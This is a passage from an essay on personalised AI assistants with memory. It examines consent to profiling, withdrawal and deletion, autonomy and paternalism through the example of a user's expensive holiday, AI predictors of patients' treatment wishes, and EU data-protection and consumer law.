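Disclosing the first fact does her only 0.01 of harm, and if she judges every later fact as though it were the first, she will never stop disclosing them. But the value peaks at 25 after 50 facts, falls to zero at 100, and reaches −200 at 200. To stop at 50, she would have to know how much the profile already contained.

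Harm may not grow this way, because once a company can identify someone, another identifying detail adds little. Most of the risk of being identified therefore comes early. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at SAP and whose wife, Maria, is expecting their second child. He thinks these facts together would probably be enough to find the person. The model he used rated 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories as being at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, and "medium" is a vague category, so the 83% figure is weak evidence.

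Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when one more step seems harmless. A user could similarly decide at the start that the assistant should delete everything after a year.

### Withdrawing and leaving

The freedom to withdraw could make up for poorly informed consent, since a user who dislikes the results can stop, but withdrawing takes some care. According to OpenAI, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved fact fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

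Jarin and colleagues found that all five assistants still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything they could. On average, ChatGPT did so in 17.8% of tests, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. When the researchers asked directly about details from ordinary conversations, deletion reduced Claude's rate from 10.1% to 0.6%, but ChatGPT's only from 35.0% to 26.7%.

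Some of what ChatGPT revealed, such as a history of ulcerative colitis, is very unlikely to have been a lucky guess. But the rates come from only two invented people and can vary a lot. Copilot's rate, for example, was about 19% after ordinary conversations and about 2% after conversations that included phrases such as "remember this". OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, so some of the remaining details may have disappeared later.

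Withdrawal is harder if the company has trained a model on the user's chats. OpenAI may do this for personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing one person's influence from a trained model can mean retraining it. One technique divides the training data into parts, so engineers need to retrain only the part of the model that used the person's data, but this is difficult with very large models.

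If a user withdraws consent but the model keeps what it learned from her, how much this matters depends on what it learned. A doctor who got better at diagnosis by treating a patient can't unlearn that skill when the patient leaves, and the patient has little to complain about. The case is similar if the model learned a general pattern from the user's chats. But if it can still reproduce facts about her, her withdrawal hasn't really taken effect.

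People also lose more by leaving as the profile improves. An assistant that has learned someone's preferences over five years is more useful to them than a new one, which would have to start again. Some people also become emotionally attached. Lee reports that many users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, were distraught when it shut down. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

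Losing a good assistant is far less serious than drowning, which is what Hume's sleeper faces if he leaves the ship. Staying can also be voluntary even when leaving would mean a large loss. People stay in jobs, for example, partly because they have become good at them. The sleeper has a stronger complaint than they do because he never chose to board. A user whose assistant had memory on by default, and who noticed only once it had become useful, is in a similar but less serious position.

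### When the assistant changes the person who renews

A user might renew her consent every year, but by then the assistant may have influenced her answer. In the month-long ChatGPT experiment, people assigned to discuss personal matters became more willing to bring such matters to AI. Someone who has changed in this way will probably give sincere consent to more profiling.

Pistilli and Trevelin describe an "autonomy trap", in which people freely authorise systems that later limit their freedom. Their examples include lenders that use a person's data to decide what credit to offer, and software that imitates a person's voice. They write mostly about training data and generated content, but an assistant that narrows what its user reads or considers would fit the description.

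Taken alone, the argument would also rule out valid consent to a mortgage, which restricts a borrower's choices for 25 years, and to medical school, which changes what a student wants. Yet people validly agree to both. The borrower knows roughly which options she is giving up, and the student expects to change and has some idea how. A user rarely knows which options an assistant will close off or how it will change her. Much of the problem is therefore that users lack information. Better warnings would help, but no one knows what to put in them.

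Even then, an assistant that knew what persuades Ruth could still use that knowledge to get her to renew. A company could avoid this by asking her on an ordinary settings page, with the same wording for everyone.

### People who never agreed

Users also tell assistants about other people. Garimella found identifying information about someone else in 703 memories, belonging to 205 of the 766 users. The information included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, and the behaviour of former partners. The people described usually don't know the entries exist and can't ask to have them deleted.

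Recording what a user says about other people can't be wrong simply because those people didn't agree to it. People discuss their mothers with therapists, who don't need the mothers' permission to take notes. But therapists keep the notes confidential and use them only to help the client. If an assistant's maker used a man's angry account of his ex-wife to choose advertisements for her, his consent would not justify it, because he can give up only his own claims. Nothing in these studies shows that companies use people's accounts of others in this way.

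One person's consent can expose others even if nobody mentions them. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority" in 2014. If enough volunteers reveal both their shopping habits and their illnesses, a company can estimate the illnesses of people who revealed only their shopping.

### Is consent to profiling a fiction?

In 2013 Solove criticised what he calls privacy self-management, in which the law gives people rights over their data and treats their consent as justifying nearly any use of it. He argued that too many organisations collect data for anyone to manage their privacy with each one separately, and that people judge disclosures one at a time although the harm comes from many disclosures combined. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor had estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take about 201 hours a year.

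By 2024 Solove had concluded that most consent to data collection is a fiction. He thinks asking people to click "accept" can even make things worse, because the company then has a record of consent and may feel entitled to do more with the data. He suggests that a company relying on people's failure to opt out is in a weaker position, which should make it more cautious. He offers little evidence for this, and American companies have collected enormous amounts of data from people who didn't opt out.

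Solove would keep consent, because some people are happy to trade their data for a discount and a government that decided every such question for them would be too controlling. He proposes that the law recognise "murky consent", which would give a company only limited permission that a regulator could overturn. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Susser argues that companies should have to disclose what they do with data even if nobody treats reading the disclosure as consent, since journalists and regulators can use disclosures that most users skip.

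### Therapy and marriage

Critics who doubt that users can consent to years of profiling may be asking for too much foresight. People who start therapy don't know everything they will discuss, and couples who marry can't foresee illness, children or how much they will change. We don't usually think this invalidates their consent. They agree to a kind of relationship and work out the details as they go. A user who wants an assistant that gets to know her could be doing the same.

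The comparison with therapy and marriage is a good answer to anyone who thinks people can consent only to what they can predict. It shows less about existing assistants, because therapy and marriage come with protections that the client or spouse didn't have to negotiate. A therapist may not exploit the client, whatever the client signed, and courts can divide a couple's property fairly if they divorce. People also grow up with a rough idea of what marriage involves, but they have had only a few years to learn what to expect from an assistant with memory.

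The relationship is also unusually broad. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, observes that different people know us in different settings and hardly anyone knows us for a whole lifetime, which limits how much influence any one of them has. A therapist doesn't usually see a client's spreadsheets, and a colleague doesn't usually hear about a coworker's childhood, but a general-purpose assistant may learn about both from the same person.

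Neil Manson and O'Neill argued in 2007 that consent waives particular norms for a particular purpose and leaves the rest in force, which explains why the protections matter. A surgical patient waives the norm against cutting her, but not the norm against reading her diary while she is unconscious. Similarly, a user who turns on memory waives any expectation that the assistant will forget her. She keeps any expectation that the company won't use what it learns against her, but whether such a norm exists for assistants is still unsettled.

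### Asking again, asking about less, and loyalty

In 2016 the legal scholar Bart Custers proposed that consent should expire. An American law on video records already sets such a limit. It once required companies to get consent each time they disclosed what a customer had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress let a single consent cover everything a person watches for up to two years.

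When an assistant asks users to renew consent after a year, the company can show them many of the inferences it has made and ask whether to keep them, which it can't do at the start. This works only if the company shows the whole profile, and the gaps that Jarin and colleagues found suggest that some companies don't yet do so. Someone also has to decide what happens when users ignore the request. If the profile stays active, renewal means little, but if the company deletes it, some people will lose something they valued because they missed an email. Pausing the profile for a few months before deleting it would be a reasonable compromise.

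Asking people to consent to each kind of inference would deal more directly with inferences they don't expect. Claude's separate switch for sensitive topics is a simple version of this. But the categories overlap, since a preference for halal food concerns both diet and religion. More choices can also leave people worse off, as in a 2014 experiment that Solove cites, where people with more privacy options felt more regret and less satisfaction with their choices. Asking about every entry would be worse still, because ChatGPT saves entries so often.

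Dividing memory by activity may suit people better than dividing it by type of inference. A user can understand "keep this in my work project" without predicting what the assistant will infer. Some participants in the software study welcomed memory that helped with a continuing project but were less comfortable with ChatGPT carrying personal information into unrelated conversations. Ireri likewise praises OpenAI and Anthropic's project memory, which keeps one project's conversations separate from the rest.

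Duties of loyalty rely least on the user's foresight. Under Solove's proposal, a company that relied on murky consent would have to put users' interests before its own, whatever they had agreed to. It would also have to use stricter consent methods for riskier uses, respect reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks to individuals or society. These duties would still protect users when they couldn't have foreseen an inference or when the assistant had changed what they wanted. The duty to avoid unreasonable risk could protect the ex-wife too, which loyalty to the user would not.

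Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal in 2019, arguing that a company can't put users first if its directors have duties to shareholders and it earns its money from advertising. Defenders can answer that doctors and lawyers also earn money from the people they must serve loyally. But patients and clients mostly pay for the service themselves, so the comparison fits a subscription better than a free service with ads.

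Even a loyal company would have to decide what its users' interests are. If it put Ruth's fitness first, it might decide that having the assistant make her feel guilty about her daughter was worth it. Ruth can judge better than the company whether she would accept that, so the company would still need to ask her.

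## Does being served by a profile strengthen or weaken autonomy?

Asking Ruth respects her autonomy only if the answer is really hers, and years of using an assistant could make that more or less likely. An assistant that books her dentist and tracks her budget gives her more time and better information for running her own life, but it may also leave her with less practice at running it. How serious that would be depends partly on what autonomy is.

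### Three accounts of autonomy

Nearly all adults have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls basic autonomy, which makes them responsible for their choices and gives others a reason not to choose for them. A personalized playlist doesn't take that away. Few people ever reach ideal autonomy, and a profile could move someone closer to it or further away. The effect may be limited to one part of life, just as a smoker may be unable to quit but manage everything else well.

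On the endorsement account, people are autonomous when they act on desires they approve of on reflection. Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires is the best-known version. A service that anticipates its user's wishes is compatible with autonomy in this sense if it acts only on the wishes the user approves of. It can reorder Ruth's coffee before she runs out, but not the cigarettes she is trying to give up, however regularly she has bought them.

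The endorsement account has more trouble with people who are glad to defer to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and forms hardly any interests of her own. Because she defers wholeheartedly, she seems to be autonomous on Frankfurt's theory. The same would be true of a user who gladly lets an assistant choose her films, holidays and opinions.

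John Christman and Alfred Mele think it also matters how someone came to have a desire. In Christman's version, roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way it developed, had they paid attention to it. For the listener whose music service played them little but metal at 16, the test is whether they would object to how they got the taste if they learned about it. To help them answer, the service would have to show them what it had played and why, as well as what they liked. But that process also shaped the listener judging it, so they may be too forgiving.

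Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy partly to counter the idea that an autonomous person needs nobody. People learn to govern themselves from parents, teachers and friends, so relying on a helper doesn't in itself make Ruth less autonomous. Marina Oshana goes further and argues that autonomy consists partly in having real power over the choices that shape one's life. Ruth could endorse everything her assistant does and still lack that power if the company could change the assistant overnight and she had no other way to manage her money. But an account this demanding seems to deny autonomy to a nun who freely vowed obedience, and so to favour some ways of living over others.

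### What a profile can do for a person

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalisation spares people the work of explaining themselves again with every request. This could free their attention for choices that matter. Suppose an assistant guesses what its user wants with probability $p$ of being right, a wrong guess costs her $L$, and answering a question costs her $c$ in time and attention. Asking her is worth the trouble when

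$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose an assistant predicts its user's choices correctly 95% of the time, and answering a question takes attention she values at 50 cents. If the assistant should ask only when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than that, it should buy a $4 yoghurt without asking, because the expected loss is at most 20 cents. It should ask about a $400 flight, where the expected loss could be $20. But this rule gives no weight to choosing for oneself. As the assistant's accuracy approaches 100%, the rule implies that it should ask her nothing, even about whom to marry.

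Some evidence suggests that delegating part of a choice can improve it. In 2000 Gerald Häubl and Valerie Trifts gave some shoppers in a simulated online store a tool that ranked products by how much the shoppers said they cared about each feature. Shoppers with the tool examined fewer products in detail and more often chose one that no other product clearly beat. But they had told the tool what they wanted, so the result is only weak evidence about profiles that a system infers from behaviour.

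A profile can also hold people to their own goals. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported in 2006 on a Philippine bank that offered customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a control group, though only 28% of those customers had accepted it. Some people want a service to hold them to their plans, but a designer can't assume that everyone with a savings goal does.

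People who find it hard to say what they need may gain the most. A man who has lost much of his speech after a stroke can do more for himself if an assistant already knows his pharmacy, his bus route and his sister's number. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, also mention speakers of dialects that language models handle badly. They add that the people worst served by the defaults may have to do the most work to adapt a system, which is a reason for it to learn from behaviour as well as instructions.

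Gârbacea also argues that if 60% of the people whose judgements train a model prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model built for the average will serve the majority. She calls personalisation a "Pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, but this is true only if the profile has no harmful effects of its own. She also cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that tests tasks such as predicting a user's product ratings or writing headlines in their style. Getting better at these tasks doesn't necessarily make the user more autonomous.

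### What it can take away

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. He added that someone who lets others choose their plan of life needs no ability except imitation. This worry applies more to some of the choices people hand to an AI assistant than to others. Someone who lets an assistant choose their yoghurt loses no skill worth keeping. But people usually learn to make large choices by making small ones, and a 15-year-old whose assistant has always picked her books may have little idea how to pick a university course.

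A profile might also narrow what a person comes across. David Holtz and colleagues tested this in 2020 in a randomised experiment on Spotify. One group received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and the other received podcasts popular among people of similar age and background. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts people streamed by 29% but lowered the variety in each person's listening by 12%. Variety across all users rose by 6%, because different people heard different things. Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have explored without them.

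A 2014 study of the film site MovieLens by Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films the site recommended narrowed slightly over time, but users who followed its recommendations saw less narrowing in what they watched than users who ignored them. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in curiosity. Still, people's choices can also narrow without recommendations. Less variety isn't necessarily less autonomy, since a chess player may want nothing but chess podcasts. On the endorsement account, it is a loss only if the listener would have wanted something else but never came across it.

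The profile may also change how people see themselves. Zhao and colleagues say one advantage of their system is that it can point out patterns in people's behaviour that those people had not noticed. This can strengthen autonomy, because nobody can approve or reject a motive they don't know they have. But people may also accept a description because a machine produced it. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek found in 2016 that when people believed an advertisement had been targeted at them because of their browsing history, they adjusted their view of themselves to fit it. After seeing an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product, for instance, they thought of themselves as greener and became more interested in buying the product.

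The effect appeared only when the description plausibly fitted what the person had done before, so the advertisements strengthened an existing tendency rather than creating one. An assistant could do the same to someone who mentions in a bad week that she is no good with people. If it keeps suggesting ways to avoid parties, she may come to treat a passing remark as a fact about her character. Kirk and colleagues describe a related risk, "essentialism", in which a system relies on simple assumptions about what kind of person its user is. They also distinguish explicit signals, which engage people in conscious reflection, from implicit ones, which leave them passive. By this distinction, a user who writes her own description has at least thought about it.

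### An expensive trip

In January Ruth told her assistant that she wanted to save for a flat, and it stored "User wants to save money." In June she asks it to book a $4,000 holiday. The assistant could book it, remind her of her savings, make her wait, or refuse.

Some of these responses would be paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with what someone does or knows, against their will and for their own good. The motive matters, so a bank that blocks the payment because it suspects a thief has Ruth's card is not being paternalistic.

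The simplest argument for booking the trip is that Ruth asked for it. Her request is newer than the stored entry and far more specific. The entry doesn't record how much she has saved since January, or whether she would give up a month's progress to see her mother turn 80. Calling the trip an impulse doesn't weaken this argument, because, as the philosopher Sarah Buss points out, acting on a whim sometimes expresses what we care about better than deliberating does. But if Ruth has forgotten that the money for the trip would come out of her deposit, an assistant that has this information and doesn't remind her has let her down.

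A reminder handles that case with little interference. The assistant might tell Ruth that the trip would use about half of her savings and ask whether to go ahead. Mill thought that a passer-by could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river, but an assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. Once Ruth knows the figures, the decision is hers. The assistant should state them once and plainly, because mentioning her daughter's future bedroom would bring back the problem of guilt. If the assistant itself suggested the holiday last week, then on the historical account it has a reason to mention that too.

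Making a user wait until tomorrow to book a flight would guard against a passing mood, but the fare might go up overnight, and if she hasn't agreed to the delay, it interferes with her choice. The delay is easier to defend if she once told the assistant to hold any purchase over $500 for a day. She may have changed her mind about that rule, so she needs a way to cancel it, perhaps with the cancellation taking effect after a day. If the airline allows free cancellation, the assistant can avoid the conflict by booking now and asking her again before the cancellation deadline.

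Refusal needs much stronger grounds. Sarah Conly, one of the few philosophers to defend coercive paternalism, argues that people predictably make mistakes that defeat their own aims, and that stopping them can serve those aims better. But she is writing mainly about laws, which citizens can debate and repeal, whereas Ruth's assistant would be overruling her because of a five-word note. Refusing would also achieve little if Ruth could book the trip herself in ten minutes. It would achieve more if the assistant controlled all her payments, but on Oshana's account it would also do more damage to her autonomy, because she would no longer have real power over her own money.

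The philosopher Uma Narayan proposes that a choice should count as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Ruth's request meets this standard. It might not if she were in a manic episode of bipolar disorder, when some people spend money they later badly need. Some psychiatric patients make advance agreements, known as Ulysses contracts, that let others overrule them during an episode. If Ruth had made a similar agreement naming someone for the assistant to call, the assistant would be carrying out her own decision if it refused to book until that person had spoken to her. Without such an agreement, an assistant that diagnosed mania from her messages and froze her spending would have no comparable authority.

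### Predicting what a patient would want

Delaying or refusing would put a prediction of what Ruth really wants ahead of what she asks for. Doctors face a different problem when a patient can't ask for anything. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube.

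In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself is expected to choose what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should settle what happens. A better predictor can help only with the factual question.

When patients can't decide for themselves, relatives often guess wrongly which treatment they would want. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor based on surveys of what people of different ages, religions and backgrounds would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a typical member of her group. Earp and colleagues therefore propose training a language model on the patient's own material,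 such as emails, health records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved.

Nobody had completed and tested such a model when its proposers published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the closest working system, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners.

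Using a model instead of relatives to predict what a patient would want is a smaller advance than it may seem. Earp and colleagues describe relatives as barely better than chance, but the 2006 review they rely on found that relatives were right about 68% of the time. They also cite as encouraging a study in which language models, given long interviews with 1,052 people, predicted those people's survey answers with about 85% accuracy. The models actually matched about 69% of the answers. The 85% comes from dividing that by 81%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The survey questions differed from medical ones, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the relatives' 68%, but none of them suggests that a model can already predict patients' wishes far better than their families can.

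Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal would fail even if the model were more accurate. If the patient's records show what she wanted, the family can read the relevant passages, with their dates and context, and doesn't need a model to paraphrase them. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will rely on what people in general say, perhaps imitating her voice convincingly. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's own statements and present them word for word.

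This advice is persuasive when someone has written that she would never want a feeding tube. It is less persuasive when the evidence is a thousand small remarks about independence, pain and family, none of which mentions a hospital. A model might find a pattern in them that no single quotation shows, but the family would still need to see the remarks to judge whether the pattern was real. Ruth's assistant could follow the same advice by showing her what she wrote in January instead of telling her what she really wants.

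In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), Marco Annoni raises a more basic objection, that giving patients the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. If matching a patient's values were enough to respect her autonomy, he argues, doctors could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have approved. He thinks other benefits could still justify a predictor, such as honouring the patient's identity and relieving her family of some of the burden.

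*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), the proposers' reply, argues that a competent person's current choice comes first. If she can't choose, doctors should follow any instructions she left, and use inferred values only if she left none. The paper adds that Annoni's standard of explicit, specific consent would also count against advance directives, which can't foresee every situation. The reply answers the placebo case, but it doesn't show that a correct prediction is an exercise of autonomy, since the patient does nothing. The two sides disagree less about what doctors should do than about whether to call it respecting autonomy.

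Patients may also care how others predict their wishes. Jakob Mainz, who defends free inference from legitimately obtained facts, raised this objection against the survey-based predictor. Earp and colleagues accept that it might also apply to their predictor, since someone might not want a hospital to infer her wishes from her social media posts. They would let people exclude sources or decline the predictor altogether. Changes of mind are harder to deal with. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, so a prediction should inform the decision without settling it.

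Another dispute is whether the predictor should predict what a person would choose or what his deeper values support. Suppose a man's terror of needles would have made him refuse an injection that he needed and, in calmer moments, wanted. Earp and colleagues now hold that the predictor should follow his deeper values and recommend the injection. This seems humane if the man is unconscious. But researchers test predictors by comparing their predictions with what competent people say they would choose. If the man said he would refuse and the model predicted that he would accept, researchers could not tell whether the prediction was wrong or reflected his deeper values.

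The same reasoning is dangerous for people who can still speak. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) warns that preference predictors also raise the question of overruling competent patients, though it does not recommend doing so. A company could appeal to Ruth's deeper values to justify refusing her holiday, and she would have no way to prove the company wrong, because it could dismiss whatever she said as another lapse.

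The model could instead draft an advance directive while the patient is well, for her to correct and sign. The proposers welcome this suggestion, which avoids much of the problem because the prediction would become her decision, as long as she read the draft critically and didn't just accept the model's description of her.

Everyday assistants will sometimes face a lower-stakes version of the hospital case. If an airline cancels Ruth's connecting flight while she is in the air without a signal, and one seat is left on the next plane, her assistant can't ask her or wait. It has good reason to book the seat, especially if she has told it to handle such problems and can cancel the booking when she lands.

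## What does the law require?

To rebook Ruth's trip sensibly, her assistant needs a record of where she is going, when she has to be there and how she likes to travel. If she lives in the European Union, its data-protection law, the GDPR, limits how a company may build and keep that record, even if nobody misuses it. American law mostly applies after a company has deceived someone, caused substantial injury or used a profile to decide something like whether to approve a loan.

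### When a company may keep a profile

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their "personal preferences". This definition covers a recommender's list of several hundred numbers as well as the sentence "User is vegetarian", provided the company can connect the list to a person.

A company needs a legal basis for any profile. Three are relevant: the user's consent, a contract that the company cannot perform without the data, and a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests don't outweigh. Consent requires a deliberate act. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that failing to untick a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a company that turns memory on by default can't claim that its users consented.

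A contract is often no better as a legal basis. In the German competition authority's 2023 case over Facebook's tracking, the Court doubted that Facebook needed to personalise what people saw, because the company could offer an equivalent service without doing so. The same objection applies to an assistant that works with memory switched off. The case for relying on a contract is stronger if a user has asked the assistant to remember an allergy, because remembering it is then the service the user requested.

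Much default memory therefore has to rely on legitimate interest, which requires the company to weigh its own interests against its users'. A regulator may disagree with the company's conclusion. In the same 2023 ruling, the Court held that Facebook's interest in personalised advertising did not outweigh the interests of users who hadn't consented. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined the maker of the chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for processing its users' data.

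Companies may also use data only for the purpose they collected it for, or for a compatible one. To judge compatibility, they must consider how the two purposes are linked, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use would affect the person, and any safeguards. This test is close to contextual integrity. Reminding a man about his racing heart when he asks for a marathon plan would probably be compatible, but using the same worry to sell him a watch probably would not, so the company would need his consent.

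The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but sets no fixed time limit. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not use all the personal data it held for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type. The maker of an AI assistant could still argue that the assistant is meant to know the user for life, and that this requires keeping all of the user's data.

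European law gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and a company usually needs explicit consent to process it. This protection extends to inferences. In 2022 the Court held that the name of someone's partner can be sensitive because it can reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data, even though the buyer may want it for somebody else. Target's estimates of pregnancy would very likely count as sensitive too, so the law does not let a company infer whatever it likes from facts it obtained legitimately. The same reasoning probably covers an assistant's note that a user prefers halal restaurants, though few users would mind such a note.

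### Seeing, correcting and objecting

Anyone can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty people used this right to obtain their ChatGPT memories, which they then gave to researchers. European regulators' 2018 guidelines apply the rights of correction and deletion to the profile itself as well as to the data behind it. A person can use these rights to fix a readable entry such as "User is vegetarian", but a viewer whose video service sent her profile as several hundred numbers would not know which number was wrong.

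Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law protects people poorly against inferences about them, partly because predictions and opinions are hard to prove false. An entry such as "User gives up easily" may be unfair but impossible to disprove. They proposed a right to reasonable inferences, under which a company would have to justify high-risk inferences before making them.

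Users can also object to profiling. A company that relies on legitimate interest must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and it must always stop profiling for direct marketing. Another rule restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the next video rarely has such effects, but according to the 2018 guidelines, advertising can, for instance when a company keeps showing ads for high-interest loans to someone it knows is in financial difficulty.

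The people users talk about have these rights too. The GDPR does not cover a man who complains privately to his assistant about his ex-wife, but it does cover the company that stores what he said about her. She could ask the company for a copy or object. However, the company may not have to notify her if that would take disproportionate effort, and she is unlikely to ask about a record she does not know exists.

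The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position. They would keep the definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But they would add an article stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, notes that many companies already rely on this basis to train models, although its legality has been disputed. For profiling, the word "operate" matters more than "develop", because running an assistant with memory is operating an AI system.

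Privacy campaigners object strongly to the change, which noyb's *AI* (2026) calls "digital expropriation". *AI* also says that member states have "passed" the change, which is misleading because the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027. The existing GDPR applies until Parliament and the member states agree.

### A feed without a profile

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from reverting to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal. Even users who find the option may keep opinions they formed under the profiled feed,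 as the experiment on X suggested.

The DSA also bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, or on any profile if they are reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor. The law is an awkward fit for assistants. Even if regulators treat ChatGPT's web search as a very large search engine, an option to search without a profile might not change what the assistant remembers in an ordinary conversation.

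### The ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other deadlines in the Act. For the main ban to apply, four things must be true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
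- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related rule covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require that anyone intended the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without their makers wanting it. That would help Ruth, whose video feed learned to make her feel like a neglectful mother. She would have trouble with the last condition, because one more hour of viewing and a bad evening are probably not "significant" harm. The Act recognises that harm can accumulate, but she would still have to separate the feed's contribution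 from everything else that made her feel guilty that year.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act*, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Neither Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on it. In the introduction, the Commission traces the proposal to a mandate to tackle addictive design and online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

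Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the DSA already has similar wording, but it covers only online platforms, and only where consumer and data-protection law don't apply. The new ban would cover every business with an online interface. An annex lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. An assistant that kept asking a user to turn memory back on might break that rule. It is less clear whether a guilt-inducing sentence from an assistant to Ruth would count as part of an interface.

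The proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, the kind of decision consumer law protects. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clause. If the company behind Ruth's free video app manipulated her into watching for another hour, it could therefore not defend itself by pointing out that she paid nothing.

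Articles 12 and 13 deal with profiles directly. Article 12 would stop businesses from targeting advertisements with profiles that use sensitive data, or at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. It mostly extends the DSA's rules to companies that aren't platforms. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm someone the business knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor or vulnerable. Under existing law, a business must tell consumers that it has personalised a price but doesn't have to explain how or why, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing*.

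Neither article would oblige a business to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but a company may escape the ban by not finding out. Sibony and colleagues approve of the definition of vulnerability because it includes personal circumstances as well as fixed categories such as age. But the definition, as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, requires a circumstance to be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereavement might qualify, but being tired at eleven at night probably would not, even if advertisements work best then.

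The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, had asked in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, no personalisation by default, and no profile-based prices except discounts. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), it nevertheless supported the proposal.

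### An off switch for addictive features

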